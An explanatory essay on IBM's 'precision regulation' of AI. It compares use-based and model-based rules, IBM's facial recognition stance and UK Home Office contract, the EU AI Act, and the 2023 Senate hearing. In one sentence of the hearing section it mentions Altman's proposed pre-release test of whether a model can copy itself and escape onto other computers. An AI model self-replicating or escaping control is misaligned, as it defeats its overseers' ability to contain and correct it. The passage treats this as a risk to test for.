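# IBM's "precision regulation" of AI: rules for risky uses instead of rules for the technology

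## What IBM proposed in 2020 and how it works

Precision regulation is IBM's name for a way of writing AI law in which rules attach to specific uses of AI and grow stricter with the risk of the use. It is one answer to a choice that any government faces when it starts to regulate AI. Take a bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan. The law can attach duties to the lending decision, so that every bank that automates it must test for discrimination, whatever software it runs. That is use-based regulation. Or the law can attach duties to the software underneath, so that a company that builds a sufficiently powerful model must test it before release, whatever its customers go on to do with it. That is model-based regulation. (In the terms of the International Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*, a model is the core software, a set of parameters that developers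 train on large datasets. A system is the product around it, with its interface, data feeds and safeguards.)

American state legislators have proposed both rules on models and rules on uses. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have put safety duties on developers of models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Texas's HB 1709, a live bill until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments (documented tests of how a system could harm people) from companies that build, distribute or use AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and insurance. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, compare the two bills. They give the usual arguments that rules on uses leave developers free to experiment, and that rules on models put the paperwork on developers and leave everyone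 else free to use the technology. They doubt both arguments, because training computation is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do, and a rule on uses can be more onerous than a rule on models because it reaches so many more people. The debate was still going in May 2026, when Stoica (2026), in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, argued against regulating AI by its capabilities.

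### IBM and its Policy Lab

On 21 January 2020, IBM published *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, a three-page paper by Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc (2020) that proposed regulating uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Hagemann in Washington and Leclerc in Brussels directed the IBM Policy Lab, which IBM has called its internal policy think tank. The Lab had been running quietly since November 2019, according to VentureBeat, and IBM (2020) formally launched it on 22 January at the World Economic Forum in Davos, with a panel hosted by its chief executive, Ginni Rometty. Hagemann had previously written about "soft law", meaning standards and codes that guide companies without binding them, and the paper relies heavily on it. It also broadens an approach that IBM had tried out on facial recognition in 2019.

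IBM was fairly open about its motives. Brody and Carville (2020), in *The next frontier in tech policy*, reported for Bloomberg that IBM wanted rules stricter than industry would write for itself but milder than governments might impose. Christopher Padilla, IBM's vice president for government affairs, told them that if companies refused to engage or just waited, governments would probably react to a bad event with "prescriptive, top-down regulation".

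IBM's proposal would affect its own business. The company has no mass-market chatbot to protect. Montgomery (2023), in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, told senators that IBM is "not a consumer-facing company". Its revenue ($67.5 billion in 2025, according to IBM's *2025 Annual Report*) comes from software, computing infrastructure and consulting for other businesses. In January 2026 IBM told investors that its generative AI business had passed $12.5 billion to date, more than $10.5 billion of it in consulting, and that clients could choose between IBM's own Granite models and other companies' models. A rule on models would therefore raise the cost of something IBM both makes and buys, while a rule on uses would burden its clients but also create paid work for IBM. IBM's *Media Fact Sheet and FAQ Global AI Action Alliance* (2021) lists tools for monitoring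 AI and reducing bias. After Montgomery's testimony, a post on the company's community site, IBM's *AI Oversight in Government Senate Judiciary Hearing*, recommended its watsonx.governance product for the concerns she had raised. The proposal could still be right, but legislators should keep in mind that IBM sells products and services in this market.

### From first assessment to five duties

Hagemann and Leclerc want every company that supplies or runs an AI system to begin with a quick assessment of how much harm the system could do. The company considers the intended use, who the end-user is, how heavily that user will rely on the output, and the level of automation. A user can rely heavily on a system even when no decision is formally automated. A loan officer, for example, may sign every decision and still approve whatever the software recommends.

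If the risk looks low, a cursory appraisal is enough. If it looks high, the company makes a deeper assessment, documents it in detail, keeps the records for a minimum period and makes them auditable. Hagemann and Leclerc do not say how long the period is or who does the auditing. A more awkward problem is that the company makes the initial appraisal itself, so a firm that rates its own system low-risk never has to keep the records that could prove the rating wrong. IBM's press release for the launch went a little further than the paper by adding government spot checks to company testing for higher-risk uses, an arrangement it called "co-regulation".

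The paper then lists five duties, which grow heavier or lighter with the risk.

1. Appoint a lead AI ethics official. This person answers for internal compliance, including whatever body (IBM suggests an AI ethics board) oversees the risk assessments.
2. Apply different rules to different risks. This is the two-stage assessment again, which appears as a duty in its own right even though it also sets the strength of the other four.
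3. Disclose. The company tells consumers and businesses what the AI system is for. It need not reveal source code or trade secrets, and for benign, low-risk uses it may not have to disclose anything.
4. Explain. If a system's decisions or recommendations could significantly affect a person, it should be able to show how and why it reached them. That means keeping audit trails of input and training data, and giving users readable documentation on matters such as the system's confidence and its errors.
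5. Test for bias, and also for robustness and security, both before sale or deployment and afterwards, and fix what the tests turn up.

The bias test is hard to write into a rule because "fair" has no single meaning that a tester could check. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) note in *Mapping AI Policy* that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them mutually exclusive. An invented example shows how two definitions can conflict. Two groups of 1,000 people apply for loans; 800 people in group A would repay, and 500 in group B. In both groups, the software refuses 10% of the people who would repay and approves 10% of those who would not, so it is fair if fairness means equal error rates. But in group A it approves 720 good borrowers and 20 bad ones, so under 3% of the approved loans fail, while in group B it approves 450 good and 50 bad, so 10% fail.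 A regulator who wanted an approval to mean the same thing in both groups would call the software biased, and the bank would have to give up equal error rates to satisfy that regulator. Hagemann and Leclerc leave the choice to "agreed-upon definitions", which others have yet to settle.

### Providers and owners

The duties also depend on a company's role. Hagemann and Leclerc call a company a provider if it contributes research, tools or programming interfaces, and an owner if it trains, manages, controls or operates the model in commercial use. One company can be both. They split the roles so that responsibility goes to whoever is better able to prevent a given harm. Providers and owners both appoint the ethics official, make the first assessment and share the testing. Owners also keep monitoring or retesting the model once it is in use, supply the documentation, and answer for compliance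 with existing law on discrimination, safety, privacy, consumer protection and employment.

Later laws mostly refer to developers and deployers, which don't quite match IBM's providers and owners. In the 2020 scheme, training a model is an owner's activity, which made sense when the firm that trained a credit model was often the firm that used it. Today one company may train a large language model and rent out access to it, and a bank that has trained nothing may build a loan tool with it. The first company is an owner because it trained the model and a provider because it supplies the interface. The bank is also an owner, because it operates the tool. Legislators who adopt IBM's split would need to specify which of the two owners retests the model, and after which changes.

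### What governments would do

Governments would mostly help with standards. IBM proposed that they designate or recognise bodies such as NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, to bring companies and others together to write definitions, benchmarks and frameworks. (Hagemann also named ISO, the international standards organisation, when he spoke to the trade publication TechTarget for *IBM's Policy Lab calls for AI regulation*.) Governments should also support testbeds, controlled settings in which researchers, companies, officials and affected communities work out how to evaluate AI systems. They should reward firms that certify to recognised standards, for instance with a liability safe harbour, which protects against some or all legal claims.

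The safe harbour is probably the strongest incentive in the paper, since a firm can roughly estimate how much certification would save it. It also has a drawback that Hagemann and Leclerc do not discuss. If a certified system wrongly turns someone down, her legal claim may be weakened or lost, so the committee that wrote the standard has in effect decided part of her rights.

Much of the rest of the proposal would be voluntary. Hagemann and Leclerc rely on the market to lead more companies to appoint ethics officials, and they ask governments to encourage voluntary standards. They say good testing can come about "without creating new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements". They also write that it is past time to move from principles to policy, and they want mandatory disclosure to be the default for many companies, but they name no penalty and no enforcing agency.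 The firmest rule in the proposal comes from existing law, under which discrimination that is illegal when a person does it is still illegal when software helps.

### One model, three uses

Suppose three companies build products on the same language model. One suggests restaurants, one screens job applicants and one supports loan decisions. (Montgomery used much the same contrast in 2023.) Under a model-based rule all three rest on a single regulated object. Under IBM's procedure they part ways at the first assessment, roughly like this:

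| | Restaurant suggestions | Screening job applicants | Supporting loan decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-user | A diner | A recruiter | A loan officer |
| Reliance | Low, since the diner can ignore it | High if the recruiter reads only the shortlist | High if the officer follows the recommendation |
| Automation | Low, since the diner chooses | Nearly complete for applicants who miss the shortlist | Partial, since the officer signs |
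| Typical harm | A bad meal | A lost chance at a job | A wrongful refusal of credit |

Few people would dispute the order of these columns. But IBM names risk factors without giving a scale or a cut-off, so it is hard for a drafter to say where "high-risk" begins. In a made-up example, the loan tool handles 100,000 applicants a year and wrongly refuses 2% of them, harming 2,000 people. The hiring tool handles 10,000 applicants and wrongly rejects 3%, or 300 people. The restaurant tool makes 10 million suggestions and 5% are poor, resulting in 500,000 bad meals. By a simple count of harms, the restaurant tool is the most dangerous of the three.

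That is absurd, so the drafter weights the harms by severity. If a lost loan or a lost job chance counts for as much as 1,000 bad meals, the totals become 2 million for loans, 300,000 for hiring and 500,000 for restaurants, and the restaurant tool still outranks the hiring tool. The expected order returns only if the drafter looks at the harm to each person instead of adding up trivial harms. Hagemann and Leclerc write of the "severity and likelihood" of harm, which is compatible with either method.

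Which tools are covered also depends on the cut-off. A threshold of 1,000 seriously harmed people a year covers the loan tool but not the hiring tool, while a threshold of 100 covers both. The higher threshold would also exempt a small lender with 5,000 applicants and the same 2% error rate, though each of its 100 wrongly refused applicants is as badly off as one refused by a big bank. A company can also argue for a lower count. The loan tool's 2,000 falls to 1,000 if the loan officer catches half the errors, but doesn't change if she signs whatever appears on the screen. IBM's reliance factor concerns this difference, but IBM gives no test for telling the two kinds of officer apart.

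Drafters can define what a law covers in words when numerical thresholds don't work, but the wording can cause problems too. HB 1709 covered AI decisions that could have a "material impact" on access to a job or a service. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a social media algorithm "decides" who sees a job advertisement, so a business that posted one there might have had to write an impact assessment.

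The example would have seemed a little contrived in January 2020. In *Testimony of David Cox*, Cox (2025), who runs AI models at IBM Research, told a Senate subcommittee that earlier AI needed its own data and training for each task, usually from scratch. Assessing such a system was more or less the same as assessing its use. He compared a language model to a Swiss Army knife, a single tool with many uses. IBM's advice did not change with the technology. Cox still wanted Congress to regulate the application, with one set of rules for summarising company filings and another for autonomous trading.

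### The poll

IBM published the paper with a survey that seemed to show public support for its approach. In the survey, 62% of Americans and 70% of Europeans preferred "precision regulation" of technology, while fewer than 10% in either region wanted "broad regulation". IBM had commissioned the survey, Morning Consult's *Technology Regulation, Climate Change, and AI* (2020), which polled 3,259 adults online in the United States and six European countries between 8 and 13 January 2020.

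The wording of the question undermines most of the result. Morning Consult asked respondents which of two descriptions came closer to their view. Precision regulation was "an approach that carefully targets policy to address harmful uses of technology", and broad regulation was "an approach that bans the use of the entire technology". Neither the paper nor the press release told readers that "broad" meant a ban. The question did not mention AI, and respondents could not choose licences, safety tests before release, duties on developers or leaving technology alone. *Effect of Contextual Information on Survey Response* (2023) recounts that survey researchers have known for decades that wording and context affect answers. More respondents chose careful targeting than a total ban, but 31% of Americans and 21% of Europeans said they did not know. The answers do suggest that few people in early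 2020 wanted to ban whole technologies.

Other questions in the same poll are more useful because they covered AI and particular duties. 65% of Americans and 74% of Europeans supported testing AI systems for fairness, bias, robustness and security, both before and after deployment. Morning Consult presented this as one of several "proposals to regulate artificial intelligence". On testing, the public was arguably asking for more than IBM was, since IBM preferred to rely on standards and incentives.

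## Deciding which uses are high-risk: facial recognition and the EU AI Act

IBM's 2020 paper gave companies risk factors to weigh but no list of dangerous uses. A statute usually needs such a list so that companies can tell in advance whether the law applies to them. IBM drew up a short list for facial recognition and later took on a contract that tested it. The drafters of the EU's AI Act wrote a much longer list, and they were still negotiating over it when ChatGPT, which wasn't designed for any particular use, became famous.

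### Three kinds of facial recognition

In 2019, after some American cities had barred their own agencies from using facial recognition, Montgomery and Hagemann set out a narrower approach in IBM's *“Precision Regulation” and Facial Recognition*. They divided the technology into three kinds:

- Face detection finds that a picture contains a face, without working out whose it is. A city can use it to estimate the size of a crowd.
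- Facial authentication compares a face with one stored profile ("1-to-1"), as a phone does when its owner unlocks it.
- Facial matching looks for a face in a database ("1-to-many"), as police do when they search for a suspect.

A blanket ban would cover all three, and Montgomery and Hagemann saw no sense in regulating a smartphone like a police body camera. They wanted rules for particular uses and users. Organisations would generally need a person's consent to authenticate their face, and a shop sign that guesses customers' age or sex would need a clear notice. Police would publish regular reports on their use of the technology, and a human would have to check its results at suitable points in an investigation. Mass surveillance and racial profiling would be banned.

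They did not define mass surveillance, but anyone drafting a rule would have to. For example, a station camera might scan thousands of passengers' faces to check them against a list of ten wanted people, and reasonable people will disagree about whether that is mass surveillance.

Montgomery and Hagemann's proposal on exports is harder to reconcile with the rest. They wanted the US Commerce Department to add facial recognition to its list of controlled products, especially products "capable of" one-to-many matching. Export officials do consider the destination and the intended use, but products are listed for what they can do, so this is partly a rule on the technology. The proposal is still sensible, because American officials cannot supervise how a foreign police force uses software it has already bought, and so could not enforce a rule on that use.

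### Krishna's letter to Congress

On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, IBM's new chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to five members of Congress. Most of the letter concerned police reform and job training, but IBM (2020) also announced that it "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" and that it opposed the use of any company's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, called this the boldest step yet by a big technology firm. However, ASIS, in *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*, relayed an Axios report that IBM would continue to support existing clients.

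Withdrawing a whole product seems odd for a company that wants governments to regulate only uses. Precision regulation is advice to governments, so IBM was free to stop selling the product, but that doesn't explain why it didn't forbid the bad uses in its contracts instead. Krishna gave no detailed reason. Apart from the politics of that month, the most likely reason is that a firm selling a general-purpose matching tool does not see the searches its customers run. Refusing to sell is therefore a safer way than a contract clause to ensure that nobody profiles people with its software. Legislators sometimes face the same problem, and then a rule on the product may be the only one that works.

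The letter also went further than IBM's earlier papers in two respects. Krishna wanted a national dialogue on "whether and how" police should use facial recognition, while the 2019 essay was mostly about how. He also wanted bias tests on AI used in law enforcement to be audited and reported. In September 2020 IBM returned to the subject of exports and called for new limits focused on one-to-many systems, according to Shepardson's Reuters report, *IBM Says U.S. Should Adopt New Export Controls on Facial Recognition Systems* (2020).

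### The Home Office contract

On 28 June 2023 the UK Home Office entered into a contract with IBM's British subsidiary for a platform that matches fingerprints and, later, faces. Its award notice describes five stages (Home Office, 2023). The first two cover fingerprint searches for law enforcement. The third moves immigration records onto the platform and installs a face-matching algorithm, the fourth adds passport and other collections, and the fifth is "Facial matching for law enforcement use-case". The notice valued the contract at £65.7 million for an initial five years; Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear* gave a corrected figure of £54.7 million.

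Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, reported for Liberty Investigates and The Verge, described the contract as IBM's return to a market it had left. Wilding pointed out that the platform would do one-to-many matching, which IBM had described in September 2020 as the type of facial recognition most likely to be used for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International told him that no use of one-to-many matching is compatible with human rights law. IBM's spokesman, Imtiaz Mufti, denied any conflict with the 2020 commitments. He said that IBM still did not offer general-purpose facial recognition and that the platform helped police and immigration officers identify suspects from stored fingerprints and photographs. It could not take in video, which a system for picking faces out of a crowd would typically need.

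IBM's reply is stronger than its critics allowed. The company had never promised to give up one-to-many matching, and its 2019 essay accepted police use with safeguards. A system built for one government department is also arguably not "general purpose". But IBM had not defined that phrase, as Biometric Update noted, so outsiders could not hold the company to it. The point about video is also narrower than it sounds, since an officer could presumably submit a still from a recording as a photograph. That would be far slower than scanning a crowd, but the system would still be searching a database for a face.

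Responsibility is hard to place in a project like this. According to the award notice, IBM's job is to run the platform and integrate the matching software. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) covers an algorithm from another company, Idemia, which the department intends to use in a new national facial matching service. If that service runs on IBM's platform, as the notice suggests, IBM supplies the platform, Idemia supplies the algorithm and the police decide whom to look for. A rule on uses would put the heaviest duties on the police. Britain had no dedicated law for this when the Home Office signed the contract. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology office, a government consultation on replacing the "patchwork" of existing rules ended only in February 2026.

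### How the AI Act sorts uses

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its tiers match IBM's 2020 scheme fairly well:

| Tier | Examples | Main duties | Closest match in IBM's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | Social scoring | Do not sell or use the system | None |
| High-risk | Screening job applicants, credit scoring | Manage risks, check data, keep records, allow human oversight, pass a conformity assessment | Detailed assessment, explanation, bias testing |
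| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI or with AI-made content | Disclosure |
| The rest | Spam filters | Almost none | Cursory appraisal |

The main difference is that IBM proposed letting each company rate the risk of its own system, while in the EU, legislators wrote a list of high-risk uses. The list covers areas such as education, employment, credit, policing and migration, and the Commission can amend it. Under a separate rule, AI can also be classed as high-risk if it is a safety component in a product the EU already regulates, such as a medical device.

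A company with a hiring tool would check roughly three things in the Act: the bans, the list of high-risk uses, and the exceptions. The Act forbids most software that infers emotions in the workplace, so a tool that scores how nervous candidates look on video would probably be banned. The high-risk list includes recruitment and the filtering of applications. A listed system escapes the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk and only does a limited job, such as a narrow procedural task, so software that puts CVs into a common format may be exempt. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and a tool that ranks applicants by their personal characteristics will usually be profiling them.

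That exception gives IBM some of what it had asked for. In its submission on the draft Act, IBM (2021) objected to treating every human-resources application as high-risk and wanted the law to separate them by use. It supported the bans. It also called some of the draft duties impossible, including the requirement that data be "free of errors", and wanted to remove regulators' power to demand source code.

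The exception partly restores a weakness of IBM's scheme, because the company decides for itself whether it qualifies, though it must document the decision. Companies also assess many of their own systems within the high-risk tier. In *The Developing Law of AI*, Kaminski (2023) noted that the draft required independent assessment of AI in products with safety rules, but let the makers of most systems that threaten fundamental rights certify themselves. She found it strange that the law was less strict about rights than about safety.

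The Act puts facial recognition in several tiers, much as Montgomery and Hagemann would have wanted. Its high-risk list leaves out unlocking a phone but includes searching a database for a suspect after the event, so the Home Office's planned police searches would probably be high-risk if the Act applied in Britain. The Act bans live identification by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people. A drawback of such sharp lines is that similar uses can fall on different sides. Kaminski relayed criticism that the draft banned live scanning by police but might have let a private company do something very similar.

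### Whether to use a system at all

Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, also objects, more fundamentally, that risk regulation is based on the assumption that people will use the technology and that the job is to reduce its harms. Regulators' preferred tool, the impact assessment, seldom covers whether anyone should use the system at all. Kaminski calls this tendency "techno-correctionist", a term borrowed from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin.

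Facial recognition is her clearest example. An agency that assesses such a system can measure how often it misidentifies people, and whether it misidentifies black women more often than white men. The agency has no comparable measure for what happens to a city when the police can follow anyone through it, so it works on reducing the error rate. If it succeeds, the result is a more accurate surveillance system, which some people will consider worse than the inaccurate one.

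The tests on Idemia's algorithm fit this description fairly well. The Home Office commissioned an independent laboratory to study the algorithm's accuracy and "equitability". Both are worth knowing, but Parliament can't determine from them whether police should be able to search for faces in passport records.

The best reply is that risk regulation can include refusing a use of AI. The AI Act bans some uses outright, which is why Kaminski treats it as a notable exception. In its voluntary risk framework, NIST tells organisations to consider alternatives without AI and lets them decide to switch a system off. Kaminski cites Alessandro Mantelero, who argues that risk assessment can and should protect human rights. IBM could add that it named off-limits uses in 2019 and publicly raised the question of whether the technology should be used in 2020.

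The EU's bans answer the objection that risk regulation can't prohibit a use outright. They don't show that impact assessments can do the same, because legislators made a political decision to ban these uses before any company had completed an assessment. A firm that has spent two years building a product is unlikely to conclude from its own assessment that the product should not exist. A drafter who takes IBM's approach should therefore write the bans into the statute and give someone other than the seller the power to add to them.

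A legislature can also decide to allow a use. POST cites 2025 Home Office research in which 64% of the public supported police use of facial recognition and 11% opposed it. For uses that a legislature allows with misgivings, Kaminski suggests conditional licences, which would permit a system for one purpose and forbid its transfer to another. Under such a licence, the Home Office could not have moved from matching immigration records to matching suspects without a new decision.

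### A chapter for models that have no particular use

A product that can do almost anything is hard to place on a list of uses. IBM noticed this problem early. It wrote in its 2021 submission that it was "of particular concern" that many of its products were general-purpose tools with which customers built their own systems. It wanted the Act to exclude such tools from the definition of an AI system, and to state that suppliers of software components and "pre-trained models" were not providers. The customer who turned a tool into a high-risk system would be responsible for meeting the Act's requirements, with some cooperation from the supplier.

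In 2021 this was a reasonable view of how companies made AI, but it would have exempted suppliers of large language models from most of the Act. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) describes how negotiators moved towards regulating these models. Member states in the Council first wanted to extend certain duties to general-purpose AI that might be put to a high-risk use, and a later Czech proposal would have applied all the high-risk duties to it. In June 2023 the European Parliament wrote separate duties for "foundation models" (models that others can adapt to many tasks), whatever their risk category.

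Parliament had first tried to fit ChatGPT into the existing list of high-risk uses. According to *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, the two lead negotiators proposed in March 2023 to classify systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this would make many harmless activities high-risk. He was right, because the same chatbot writes birthday poems and rejection letters, and listing it would classify all of its uses as high-risk.

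Industry lobbied hard on AI, and Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings on the subject that members of the European Parliament registered in 2023, two-thirds of them with companies and trade associations. Microsoft told the Commission that rules should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", which is close to IBM's slogan. In IBM's *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*, Montgomery and two colleagues argued that any framework should concentrate on deployers, promote transparency and distinguish between kinds of business. Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023) lists the software alliance BSA among the signatories of a letter against strict duties on general-purpose systems, and BSA's *Tech-à-Tech Featuring IBM’s Jean-Marc Leclerc* (2024) presents IBM as a member. LobbyFacts'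 *IBM Corporation (IBM)* records declared EU lobbying costs of between €1.75 million and €2 million for 2020, on all subjects together.

Foundation models were still among the topics to settle in the fifth round of negotiations, which produced a political agreement on 8 December 2023 (Council of the EU, 2023). The final Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, and RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* explains that the chapter's duties come on top of any others that apply. Providers of these models must document them, give information to the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous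 behaviour, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, regardless of how the model is used. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Training it on twice as much text would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations and exceed the threshold. The provider may then argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission may also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

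Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, asks whether the new category departs from the Act's original risk-based design. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the category inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach. *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation* warns that compute thresholds may lock in particular technologies and business models.

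They have a point about the threshold, but the chapter contains two kinds of duty that should be judged separately. Even a use-based law needs the duty to inform companies that build on a model, because a bank cannot properly explain or test its loan tool if the supplier of the underlying model shares no information. IBM accepted in 2021 that suppliers should cooperate. The duties on systemic risk cover harms that may come from people who will never fill in an impact assessment, such as a criminal who uses a model to attack a computer network. Legislators who want to act against those harms before a model is released have to put at least some duties on its developer, which they cannot do through a list of uses.

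### The code of practice and IBM's change of tone

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Commission published a code of practice to help companies meet them while standards bodies work on technical standards. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) analyses the code. IBM, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, but Meta refused. Signing probably required less of IBM than of the others. IBM's *What is the Artificial Intelligence Act of the European Union* places its Granite models under the general-purpose rules, but these models are small compared with those of the largest developers, and the code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

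The 2024 text of the Act set the high-risk duties to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. TNW's *‘Europe is not the US’* (2025) reported that by the middle of 2025, Sweden's prime minister, the head of Bosch and a technology lobby were among those who wanted to postpone parts of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Later amendments may have changed the dates in the 2024 text.

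IBM's public statements about European regulation have become more critical over the same period. In May 2023 Montgomery told US senators that the Act's conception was "very consistent" with precision regulation. On 16 November 2026 Krishna told the Indian news agency IANS that "Europe is the only place where they regulate so hard that innovation becomes hard" (*India ready to play a bigger role on global AI stage*, 2026). He also said that over-regulation had left Europe with "no ecosystem at all".

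The dates don't support the explanation that the Act changed in between. Parliament voted for duties on foundation models a month after Montgomery spoke, but in March 2024 IBM (2024) applauded the final Act, including its chapter on models, and Montgomery called it "comprehensive, smart AI legislation". That September, IBM's *Open, Collaborative, Competitive* (2024) asked European leaders to make the Act work in practice and avoid adding more rules.

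Krishna may have been thinking of European rules in general, since his reported remarks did not mention the Act and he was in New Delhi, praising India's lighter approach. "No ecosystem at all" is an exaggeration, as France's Mistral builds its own general-purpose models. His complaint is compatible with Montgomery's praise. Precision regulation holds that rules should apply to risky uses instead of the technology, but it does not limit the number of rules or their cost, so a legislature can follow IBM's design closely and still produce a law that IBM's chief executive finds too heavy.

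## Choosing who enforces the rules: the 2023 Senate hearing and US policy since

A law that sorts uses by risk still needs someone to enforce it, and IBM did not say who that should be in its 2020 paper. On 16 May 2023, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee spent much of a three-hour hearing on who should enforce AI rules. Montgomery testified for IBM. The other witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT six months earlier, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a prominent critic of current AI.

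### Three plans

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make as "queen or king for a day", and the answers are the easiest place to compare the plans. The official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

Altman proposed an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He also proposed safety standards that a model would have to meet before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would audit whether the model met them.

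Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies to medicines, so that someone would examine a product before it reached 100 million people. He also wanted a "nimble monitoring agency" to follow products after release, with authority to recall them, and public funding for AI safety research. He would not have stopped research or releases to as many as ten million people.

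Montgomery proposed four things: different rules for different risks, a clear definition of high-risk uses, transparency towards people who deal with an AI system, and impact assessments for high-risk uses. These mostly repeated the 2020 paper, but IBM had relied heavily on voluntary standards then, and Montgomery now wanted the law to require the assessments. She was less clear about who would enforce the rules. When Kennedy asked "Governance by whom?", she spoke of "technology governance, organizational governance, rules" and named no regulator. She expressed her preference for existing regulators when other senators questioned her.

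| | Montgomery | Altman | Marcus |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | A high-risk use | A model above a capability threshold | Release to a very large public |
| Main check | The company's own impact assessment | Safety tests and an outside audit | Outside review of the case for safety |
| Enforcer | Existing regulators | A new licensing agency | A new monitoring agency |
| Power to stop a product | Whatever the regulator already has | Refuse or withdraw the licence | Block release or recall the product |

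In her written testimony, Montgomery defended her plan by comparing AI to a wrench. People use wrenches to assemble desks and to build aeroplanes, and the rules for each depend on what it is for, not on the wrench. Aviation regulators care whether a mechanic's torque wrench is accurate, but they make the repair shop responsible for that, which supports her comparison. However, a repair shop can check a wrench against a gauge, while a bank needs the developer's help to check a language model.

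Montgomery's testimony allowed for this. She asked Congress to make developers disclose technical information about how they built a model and how it performs, along with the data they trained it on. Developers would have this duty no matter how the model was later used, so IBM's plan included a rule on the technology itself.

### What Montgomery said about an agency

Near the end of the hearing, Senator Peter Welch counted two of the three witnesses as favouring a new agency. Montgomery was the exception, but her answers were less settled than his count suggests.

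Senator Lindsey Graham asked all three witnesses whether there should be an agency to regulate AI. Altman and Marcus said yes. Montgomery said she would have "some nuances" and wanted to build on what was already in place. When Graham asked her again whether there should be an agency, she said, "I don't think so." He then asked whether a company should need a licence to produce AI tools. "Some of them, potentially, yes," she replied, and she was returning to the need to define risks when he moved on.

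Her answer on licences was ambiguous. She may have meant licences for a few dangerous uses, which would fit precision regulation well enough, since regulators already approve some medical software before anyone can sell it. But Graham had asked about producing the tool, so she may instead have been agreeing with Altman's plan to require a licence to produce it.

Her main reason, she told Senator Chris Coons, was that Congress should not slow down action on "real risks right now" and that existing regulators had made clear they could act in their own fields. When Coons objected that those regulators lack resources and many of the legal powers they need, she agreed.

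Senator Cory Booker pointed out that several federal agencies regulate cars, and asked IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, whether she could imagine the need for a specialised, nimble agency for AI. She answered, "Oh, absolutely. Yes." He then asked whether she would encourage Congress to work out the right one. She rephrased this as making sure that Congress has the skills and resources to regulate "the uses of the technology" and to understand emerging risks, and said yes.

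The most reasonable reading is that IBM did not want to wait for a new agency or to have one that governed the technology itself, but could accept a specialist body that governed its uses. Citing the testimony as opposition to every kind of AI agency overstates IBM's position.

### Are existing regulators good enough?

Banking is the best case for IBM's position. In an interview, Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, Krishna said that banking regulators "did not say that AI is a different technology" and were always going to regulate the use. A bank examiner investigating a loan tool already knows how lending works, which records to demand, and what discrimination law forbids. Staff at a new AI agency would have to learn all of that, along with hiring and medicine.

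The case is much weaker for harms that belong to no sector. Montgomery herself ranked election misinformation among the gravest risks, and no American regulator is responsible for policing it in general. She conceded that many of the issues "span multiple domains". Marcus thought agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission could respond in some ways, but he wanted a cabinet-level organisation because the risks were numerous and expertise was scarce.

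The subcommittee's two leaders had doubts about agencies of any kind. Richard Blumenthal, the chair, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, said that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientists. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to watch.

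Neither warning is a strong argument for IBM's position, because existing agencies can be outmatched or captured as easily as new ones. A licensing agency may be more vulnerable, though, because it would deal with a handful of companies that would employ most of the people qualified to work for it. Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had proposed. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend qualified people to the senator.

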